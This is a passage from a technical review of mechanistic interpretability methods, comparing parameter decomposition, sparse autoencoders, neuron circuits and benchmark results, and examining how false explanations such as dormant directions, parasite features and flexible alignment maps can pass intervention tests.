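VPD can find components that are nearly always in use, as the pair for recent tokens shows, but separating several of them is difficult. Suppose two mechanisms each need one subcomponent, and each mechanism is used at half of the positions, independently of the other. If the decomposition separates them correctly, an average of one subcomponent is important per position. If each subcomponent mixes both mechanisms, both subcomponents are needed whenever either mechanism is used, which is at three quarters of the positions, so the average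 is 1.5. Training therefore favours the correct separation. If each mechanism is used at 99% of positions, the averages are 1.98 and 1.9998, so the advantage is tiny, and at 100% there is none. In theory, then, the method fails only for mechanisms used at every position. How close to that limit it works in practice is an open question.

### Larger models

VPD has so far decomposed only small models in full. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that one obstacle is the training signal, which has to travel back from the final output through every later layer. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the rank-one pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output directly, while also training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. ASPD pairs each piece with one feature and switches the piece on exactly when that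 feature is active, so the feature describes when the piece is used.

The researchers compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. To test interpretability, they gave a language model four examples on which one piece is active and one on which a different piece is active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
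|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the direct training signal added | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They also removed the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's pieces confined the change 6.7 times as well as removing random pieces, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. In Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder did better than ASPD (4.3 times against 2.7).

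VPD's scores on the two larger models are close to guessing, which is a bad sign for its use at that scale. The low scores may partly reflect how VPD was set up, since it needs careful tuning for each new model and its developers designed it to decompose all of a model's matrices together. Adding the direct training signal to VPD helped only a little, so that signal alone does not explain ASPD's lead.

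ASPD reaches larger models partly by dropping the loss that makes the pieces add up to the original weights and the losses that make unimportant pieces removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested these losses and found that their effects on the scores were mixed or harmful. But the scores measure whether pieces are interpretable and whether edits stay local, and a decomposition that memorized its inputs in small groups might do well on both. Without those losses, ASPD has no built-in protection against splitting. It is also closer to a transcoder, which the paper treats as a special case of its method.

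The figures for Qwen-3-8B also come from a single attention matrix, not a decomposition of the whole model. Cao and colleagues decomposed only GPT-2 small throughout, splitting its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They looked for the mechanism behind the Mary and John task in this model and found pieces in the expected heads for detecting repeated names, for induction and for steering attention away from the repeated name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. Some pieces were less specific than the known circuit would suggest. For example, one piece in an induction head responds to a token after any name, rather than only to a token after "John".

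## Which units should count as components

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition replace a network's own parts with learned ones. Most circuit discovery keeps attention heads and MLP layers as they are, which costs less and adds no approximation error. The case for learned parts rests on an argument with three steps:

1. A network spreads a single computation over many neurons, heads or layers.
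2. Each neuron, head or layer takes part in several computations.
3. A graph of these units is therefore larger and harder to read than a graph of the right components would be.

The existence of polysemantic neurons and heads supports the second step. Sharkey and colleagues also cite signs that some representations span several layers, and experiments suggesting that single layers are too coarse a unit.

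Suppose two neurons hold f + g and f − g, where f and g come from unrelated computations. Explaining f requires both neurons, and each also carries g. As computations spread across more neurons, the number of connections grows faster than the number of units. If one computation occupies 100 neurons and feeds another that occupies 100 neurons in the next layer, the single connection between the computations could become 10,000 connections between neurons. But a graph of neurons could still be small if each computation uses only a few, so the claim that the graph will be large needs separate evidence.

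### Ranking the connections between heads and layers

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same models, prompts and measures. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

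In the circuit track, each method scores the network's edges or nodes, and the researchers build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit C they compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference between two answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out heads that push the output away from the right answer can outperform the full network, which raises CPR but worsens CMD.

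A method whose circuits fail at every size up to half of the edges would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, about what random circuits scored. A person might be able to read only circuits with at most 1% of the edges, and these cover just 1% of the area used to compute each score, so a good score is weak evidence that a method finds readable circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later submissions to the benchmark. The last rows of the table show two of them. Each cell gives CMD, then CPR.

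| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
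| Integrated gradients on single coordinates | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Average of attribution and mask scores | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edges with stable scores | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

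EAP-IG with moving inputs did best on average among the original methods. Patching each edge separately gives exact effects but did poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that separate effects may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. On a network trained to contain a known circuit, this method scored 0.28, below 0.44 for random edges and 0.81 for EAP-IG with moving activations. A score of 1 means that every true edge ranks above every other edge.

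On Llama, EAP-IG reached a CMD of 0.01 or less on the name and arithmetic tasks, but the best original score on the harder science questions was 0.18. The later submissions also had uneven results. The method that keeps edges with stable scores got 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. Another submission, which scored whole paths from input to output, had a CMD on the name task of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen.

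Nearly all of these methods rank edges between the same heads and MLP layers, so their scores are little help in deciding which units are best. The exception is the row for single coordinates, where the result depends on how the benchmark counts edges. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one of the node's d coordinates as 1/d of them. Including one coordinate of a node with 100 outgoing edges therefore counts as 100/d edges, even if only one of the 100 matters.

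### Locating the variables of an algorithm

The benchmark's other track is more relevant to the choice of units, because it uses interchange interventions to compare how well different units match the variables of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For example, the base prompt might have options A to D, with D correct, and the source prompt might have options E, Z, F and L, with F, the third option, correct. Replacing the base prompt's position with the source prompt's should make the model answer C, and replacing the letter should make it answer F.

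The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from the shared task.

| Units | Answer position, colours | Answer position, science | City's country | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
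| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| The same, with a simple nonlinear step | – | – | 70 (79) | 53 (65) |
| The same, with a small network | 81 (94) | – | 70 (78) | – |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions, while the other methods use those predictions only to choose among ready-made units. Comparing coordinates with sparse autoencoder features is fairer, since a learned mask selects both using the same information. The autoencoder features were generally no better than coordinates, which suggests that they offer little advantage for finding known variables. The result is weaker evidence about whether they help find variables nobody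 has thought of.

The nonlinear versions raised accuracy on the country variable by 12 points. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps can find features the model does not contain, so the nonlinear versions' scores need further checks before anyone treats the features as components.

Mueller and colleagues call any single coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron". In most of these tests the vector is the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The result therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are at least as good as autoencoder features.

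For attention heads, the name task only mildly supports the first step of the argument. In GPT-2 small, the best assignment of whole S-inhibition heads gave the position signal to three heads and the name signal to the fourth, with mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82 in the predicted logit differences. Using directions within the heads lowered these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads therefore separate the two signals to some extent, but directions separate them better. The attention subcomponents that act across several heads are stronger evidence that a head can be the wrong unit.

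### Circuits of MLP neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, researchers at Stanford and Transluce, an AI research organisation, dispute the last step of the argument. They say earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the activations of its neurons. If a neuron writes the vector (2, −2, 6, 4), it changes four output coordinates, so a circuit of coordinates needs four units where a circuit of neurons needs one. This criticism seems to apply to the earlier test in which neuron circuits in Pythia-70M needed about 1,500 nodes.

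They repeated that test's subject-verb agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Circuits of autoencoder features were somewhat smaller still when the researchers used integrated gradients, but not when they used another attribution method, RelP.

RelP computes gradients in a copy of the model that freezes attention patterns, normalization factors and part of each activation function at their values for the current prompt. A gated neuron then reduces to a product of two inputs. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both so that they add up to 6. Like integrated gradients, it splits an interaction equally between its sources.

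With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The comparison with autoencoders is mostly fair, because both tests use the same model, sentences, ablation and output measure. Any remaining bias probably favours the autoencoders, because of their error nodes. Neurons were also competitive in two Gemma-2 models, even against larger dictionaries.

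This is good evidence that neuron circuits can have few nodes, at least for agreement, but they can still need many edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, and the researchers say that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons to interpret easily.

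The evidence for RelP as a general improvement is also weaker than the paper suggests. On Llama in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching. That test used attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, so it didn't test RelP on neurons.

In one case study, RelP found a circuit of 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic had found with cross-layer transcoders in another model. Rescaling the neurons in a group changed the model's first answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

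Some of the neurons fit their groups only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is words ending in "un". We would expect this if units serve several computations. A small circuit can therefore still be hard to interpret, because each node has roles unrelated to the prompt.

### A common measure of size

Counting nodes is misleading when the nodes contain different amounts of machinery. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer and attention heads of 128 dimensions. From these figures we can calculate how many numbers define each kind of unit, leaving out biases:

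| Unit | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Single weight | 1 |
| MLP neuron | 1,536 |
| Transcoder feature | 1,536 |
| Rank-one piece of an attention matrix | 1,536 |
| Rank-one piece of an MLP matrix | 3,840 |
| Cross-layer feature that starts in the first layer | 3,840 |
| Attention head | 393,216 |
| MLP layer | 4,718,592 |

The Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while the graph for "The princess lost" has 150 subcomponents. The 26 heads contain about 5.1 million numbers and the 150 subcomponents at most 0.6 million, so the circuit with fewer nodes is more than eight times as large. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it does show that node count can be a poor measure of a circuit's size.

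Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with transcoders on three measures: active units per weight matrix or transcoder, active units needed to reconstruct each MLP output, and total active parameters. The subcomponents' advantage on all three depended on the training objective, so a common measure of size is not enough to compare methods that were optimized for different things.

The number of parameters is an imperfect measure too, because it counts the existing weights of a neuron the same way as the new weights of a transcoder. It also leaves out the importance function that parameter decomposition needs and the connections that make the neuron circuits unreadable.

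A circuit's size also depends on the test it has to pass. The bracket graph that Bushnaq and colleagues pruned without an adversary had only 14 subcomponents, but it failed completely under adversarial masks, so we can't compare its size with that of a circuit that passed the adversarial test.

Small units are useful only if people can tell what they do. In a test where a language model had to pick the one passage on which a unit was inactive, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. So far, parameter components are therefore not clearly easier to interpret than transcoder features. The best arguments for them are that they apply to attention as well as MLP layers and that they do not split when more of them are available.

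Comparing all the candidates on one network would do much more to settle the question. The four-layer model is a good place to start because it already has transcoders and a parameter decomposition. Researchers would add circuits of neurons and heads, find every circuit with the same attribution method, and require each to survive the same random and adversarial ablations. They would count nodes, connections, active parameters and error terms, and train the learned units on the same objective. Then they would give the circuits to people who don't know which method produced them and ask them to predict how the model behaves on new prompts and under new ablations. If neurons led to equally good predictions at the same total size, learned components would be hard to justify for MLP layers. Worse predictions from neurons would provide the evidence that the last step of the argument against them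 currently lacks.

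## Does passing an intervention test show that the mechanism has been found?

Researchers have found several ways for a false explanation to pass an intervention test. They usually accept an explanation once an intervention changes the output as the explanation predicts. But an intervention can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and information may then take a route the network does not normally use.

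### Dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole activation. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the illusion needs two perpendicular directions. One differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it does not differ between inputs but would change the output if activated.

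Suppose these directions are the two coordinates of a layer, and the activations on two inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Later layers use only the second coordinate. If we replace the first input's component along the diagonal axis (1, 1)/√2 with the second input's, the first input's activation becomes (0, 1), and the output changes. The patch turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, although the network never connects the two.

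Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on the null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real variable can also lie partly in the null space. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Suppose an earlier layer writes a variable to both coordinates, so that its two values are represented as (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers still use only the second coordinate. The diagonal is then the right axis for the variable, even though its first coordinate has no effect.

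In this example, we can distinguish the two cases by patching only the coordinate that later layers use:

| Case | Base | Source | Patched along the diagonal | Only the second coordinate patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant direction | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Real variable | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The narrower patch still changes the second coordinate if the variable is real, but not if the direction was dormant. The reply is therefore right that using the null space does not by itself invalidate a result. The check is harder in the residual stream because so many later components read each activation that few directions have no effect.

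### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A more general problem is that a flexible enough alignment map can pass the test by working as a lookup table. Suppose a network has a different activation for each of four inputs, and a map translates each activation into two parts, one for the algorithm's variable and one for everything else. If both parts differ between all four inputs, they can be combined in 16 ways, only four of which occur in ordinary runs. A flexible map can translate the other 12 combinations back into whichever activations produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

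*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

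They also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, and tested them on models that could not do the task. For the Mary and John task, their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The maps reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model did not start to learn the task until around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. A randomly initialized model has not learned an algorithm for choosing names, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

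Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, the results of the comparisons were much easier to find with linear maps in the first layers than in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Even an unrestricted map shows how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, which Geiger and colleagues are willing to call implementation in a minimal sense. But they want stricter maps when an explanation has to predict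 behaviour on new inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that the variables they located helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

This reply is convincing about control, but most researchers who claim to have found an algorithm mean more than control. Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps were hard to find. They were for one algorithm, which stores the first input and stayed at about 50%, but not for the name task, so we can't rely on the difficulty of the search to prevent false results.

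Testing on new inputs offers better protection. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested it on different names. Wu and colleagues had earlier found alignments in a random LLaMA model, and those also failed on changed prompts.

Researchers could also allow only linear maps, but these would miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They note that researchers never settled the same debate about probes trained on activations.

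### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false results. Distributed alignment search reads and writes along the same axis. A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w, as long as r·w = 1:

h′ = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b)w

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show how this can connect unrelated properties. Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1), and another determines whether the next verb is singular (below 0) or plural (above 0). "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the new activation is

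(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The model now continues with "are", as if it used plural verbs for women. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

A rotation can't amplify the difference in this way. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the first coordinate were −2 for men and 2 for women, the same rotation would give (0, 1), and the verb would be plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce parasite features, although rotations need the groups to be further apart.

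They tested this false rule of grammar in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. This map controlled the verb well in many layers, and better than a rotation did. It also did better in Qwen2-1.5B, where its highest score was 2.83 and the rotation's was 2.03 (the scores are roughly logarithms of odds). In GPT-2 medium, however, the rotation reached 2.53 and the more flexible map 2.46, so rotations may be finding parasite features too.

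Researchers can reject this rule without an intervention, because the unmodified model continues a sentence about one woman with a singular verb. Sutter and colleagues also trained the map to leave the output unchanged when both subjects had the same gender, although the rule would require a plural verb when both were women. The experiment shows what the map can do, but it is unlikely to resemble a mistake researchers would make.

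Their second experiment is more worrying because the algorithm it tests is plausible. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a 1. If the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none, replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not found this variable reliably, but the more flexible map did.

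Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model connected the carry to a change of 10 by training the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 10. A carry has no arithmetic connection to a change of 7, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the variable as proposed.

They also moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. The direction that separated prompts with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For real subject-verb number agreement, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the prompts were already in the regions that gave the right outputs. Removing the plane from the addition model lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge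 that the model could have compensated for the removal, but together these results are strong evidence against the map. The model may still store the carry in another form.

A parasite feature, unlike the nonlinear maps, can also work on new words. In another experiment, the map used whether a review was about food or entertainment to control whether Llama called it positive or negative. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, but the intervention still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Checking that patched activations look normal may not help either, because an intervention can move an activation to a value that the model produces on other inputs.

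### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit even without unrelated features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several circuits and several algorithms can fit the same small network. The OR unit shows why several circuits can fit, since either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

The task of adding three numbers shows how the same thing can happen with algorithms. Suppose a network stores x, y and z in separate coordinates and adds them in a single step. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 9), we can patch along a different axis for each of three algorithms:

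| Algorithm | Axis | Patched activation | Network's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y first | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (4.5, 5.5, 3) | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Adds y and z first | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 7, 8) | 16 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| Adds x and z first | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5.5, 2, 7.5) | 15 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

All three algorithms have an IIA of 100% on every pair of inputs, even though each axis comes from an ordinary rotation. Interventions on a fixed group of neurons could distinguish the algorithms, but a search can choose a new axis for each algorithm. The network implements all three in the minimal sense, but we can see from the weights that it doesn't add any two of the numbers before adding the third.

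Non-uniqueness is a different problem from parasite features. Sutter and colleagues point out that even if only one alignment fits, it could still be parasitic.

### The charge against learned masks

Bushnaq and colleagues think the subnetworks found with learned masks are unlikely to be faithful to the network. Methods that use these masks remove exactly the weights that the mask selects for removal. But if those weights are irrelevant, partly restoring some of them should do no harm. The researchers consider it very unlikely that the masks would still work if an adversary chose which weights to restore and by how much.

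They argue this from the way the methods work and cite no adversarial tests of the masks. The available evidence, Drori's unfaithful circuits and the bracket graph that failed under adversarial masks, supports their criticism only indirectly, because neither is a test of a mask over the individual weights of an ordinary network.

The charge is also slightly too simple, because Csordás and colleagues drew random masks during training and so ran their networks with different combinations of weights. But once a weight's logit has fallen to −5, that weight returns in only 0.7% of the samples, so late training provides little evidence about what happens when many removed weights come back.

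The addition network would suit a direct test. Researchers could keep the addition subset, which works perfectly alone, and restore random selections of the other weights to varying degrees, then let an adversary choose what to restore. If accuracy collapsed under random selections, the subset would depend on the absence of particular other weights, and the criticism would be right. If only a long adversarial search caused a collapse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has the same weakness.

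Bushnaq and colleagues respond to this in two ways. They say their test may be too strict, since the adversary can remove one piece of a component and leave the rest. They also argue that a short description is worth having if it is wrong only for extremely rare combinations of ablations and inputs. Both answers are reasonable, but people who use learned masks could also give the second. We would need to know which ablations matter in practice before holding either method to a stricter standard.

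### What counts as a refutation

The approaches differ in which results would count against an explanation, and each leaves room for a different kind of mistake:

| Approach | Result that counts against an explanation | False explanation that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching the site has no effect | A direction that works through a dormant pathway |
| Circuit discovery | The behaviour disappears when everything outside the circuit is ablated | A circuit that could do the task but is not the one the model relies on |
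| Causal abstraction | The network and the algorithm disagree after an interchange intervention | A variable that the alignment map creates |
| Attribution graphs | Suppressing a feature does not have the predicted effect on later features | A replacement model that reaches similar results by another method |
| Learned masks | The subnetwork fails, or masks do equally well on a random network | A subnetwork that works only if particular other weights are absent |
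| Parameter decomposition | An adversary changes the output by ablating supposedly unimportant components | A decomposition that survives only weak adversaries |
| Reading the weights | The weights predict behaviour that the network does not show | An interaction between features that never occur together |

Researchers can often defend an explanation that has failed a test. If an interchange intervention gives the wrong output, they can blame the alignment map and try another layer or more dimensions. If an ablation has no effect, they can suggest that a backup component took over. These defences may be correct, but every new attempt is another chance for a false explanation to pass. A test is more convincing if the researchers choose the map, the inputs and the kind of ablation before running it.

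### Networks with planted algorithms

Researchers can measure how often false explanations pass an intervention test if they already know the network's algorithm. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits. Such networks can expose errors that researchers couldn't detect if the algorithm were unknown. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, for example, patching each edge separately was worse than chance at identifying a planted circuit's edges, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly.

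Networks with known mechanisms can also show that a false algorithm can get a perfect score on an intervention test. Suppose we build a network that stores x, y, z and p = x + y in four coordinates and then outputs p + z. This network adds x and y first, but it can pass a test for an algorithm that adds y and z first. The test can use a linear map that adds the change in y + z to z. For the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 6, 9), y + z rises from 5 to 15, so the map raises z from 3 to 13. The output becomes 3 + 13 = 16, which matches the false algorithm's prediction of 1 + 15 = 16. The two match for every pair of inputs.

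No rotation can achieve this by patching a single axis, so restricting the maps to rotations would prevent the mistake. An ablation would also give a clue. The map reads the coordinate for y, which the rest of the network doesn't use, so setting that coordinate to a constant leaves the ordinary output unchanged.

Success on networks with planted algorithms would not show that a method works on language models. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, which may store many features in superposition. InterpBench's networks are more realistic, but their training relies on interchange interventions, so it is partly circular to use them to test whether such interventions identify the right algorithm. The planted algorithm also may not be the only one that fits the network.

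A better experiment would use groups of networks that give identical outputs but have different planted algorithms. To add x, y and z, for example, one network might add x and y first, another might add y and z first, and a third might add all three at once. Researchers would use each method to identify the algorithms without knowing which network is which, with the same data and the same amount of searching. If a method accepted the wrong algorithms as often as the right one, passing would not be evidence of which mechanism the network uses. The researchers could then add further checks, such as testing new inputs, removing the directions a map uses, and adversarial ablation, to see which checks reject false explanations without rejecting true ones.

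The same idea could work in a real language model. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights. The neuron cannot affect the model's behaviour, so any explanation in which it controls the verb is false by construction. Researchers could add many such neurons and count how often each method includes them in its explanations, while checking that the method still finds the real mechanism for number agreement. This would give an error rate for one kind of false explanation, even in a model that nobody fully understands.

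## Explanations of one prompt, one task or the whole network

An explanation can be right about the inputs researchers tested and wrong about others. For example, the neuron y = ReLU(a + b + c − 1) acts as an AND unit for a and b in a dataset where c is always 0, but adds them in one where c is always 1. Each description would pass any test on its own dataset and fail on the other.

The approaches differ in how many inputs they are meant to cover. An attribution graph describes a single prompt. A circuit or a learned mask describes the dataset that researchers used to find it, such as a few hundred sentences about Mary and John. Causal abstraction covers a task, including counterfactual cases in which one intermediate result comes from another input. Methods that start from the weights, including parameter decomposition, are meant to cover every input.

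### Circuits found from different inputs

Makou and colleagues changed the words in a task without changing the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training data, and added a fifth condition that drew from all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

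Circuits for different bands kept different connections mainly because repeating the search gives a different circuit each time, rather than because the circuits were specialized. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands had 37% of their combined connections in common, and two circuits from the same band had only 38%. Circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of the model's connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band.

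The circuits also worked well on each other's inputs. In the largest model, their average accuracy was 88% on their own band and 86% on the other conditions. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization because the different circuits apparently perform the same computation.

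To check that they could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model copies from the prompt or answers from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. Circuits found for one rule were 99.9% accurate on that rule and 58% accurate on the other.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They replaced activations from one band with activations from another, and the four larger models gave the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But they replaced the whole residual stream vector at the last token, usually in one of the last few layers. At that point the vector almost determines the answer, regardless of how the model computed it, so the test could have succeeded even if the two bands used different mechanisms.

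The average accuracies also obscure the fact that some circuits work less well on rarer words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the search keeping more connections for rare words. That is plausible, but a circuit that lacks a connection needed for rare words still fails to explain how the model handles them, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

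Researchers can miss such gaps if they use the lenient test described earlier, which keeps all outgoing connections of the selected components. Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections, running the search at least three times and keeping the connections found in most runs.

Changing a prompt's structure may affect the circuit more than changing its words. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and others (2026), who found systematically different circuits for different templates of the Mary and John task.

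### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Repeated searches can also give a formal guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap the following procedure around an existing circuit discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p and run the search on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a component or connection if more than a share τ of the searches include it, after allowing for sampling error.
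3. Leave out all the others, including those on which the searches disagree.

Suppose somebody now edits the dataset by adding, removing or replacing r examples. A search is unaffected if the random deletions happen to remove all the edited examples, which has a probability of at least pʳ. The edits can therefore change the share of searches that include a component by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

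r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the setting used for images, this allows one edit. For p = 0.99, it allows 59 edits, the largest number that Anani and colleagues report, but each search then uses only about 1% of the examples.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged within this limit, which seems too strong. Suppose a search includes a component whenever at least one of six particular examples remains. With p = 0.6, the search includes the component 95.3% of the time, which passes the 95% threshold. Removing one of the six examples lowers the share to 92.2%, so the component no longer passes. The formula guarantees only that most searches would still include it.

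The procedure removes a lot of unnecessary structure. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 38–75% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were just as accurate. In an image network, they seemed much more accurate, with the best accuracy rising from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image networks often misclassify.

But the full network scored only 7% on those photographs. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that scores this much higher than the network does not faithfully explain how the network handles those images.

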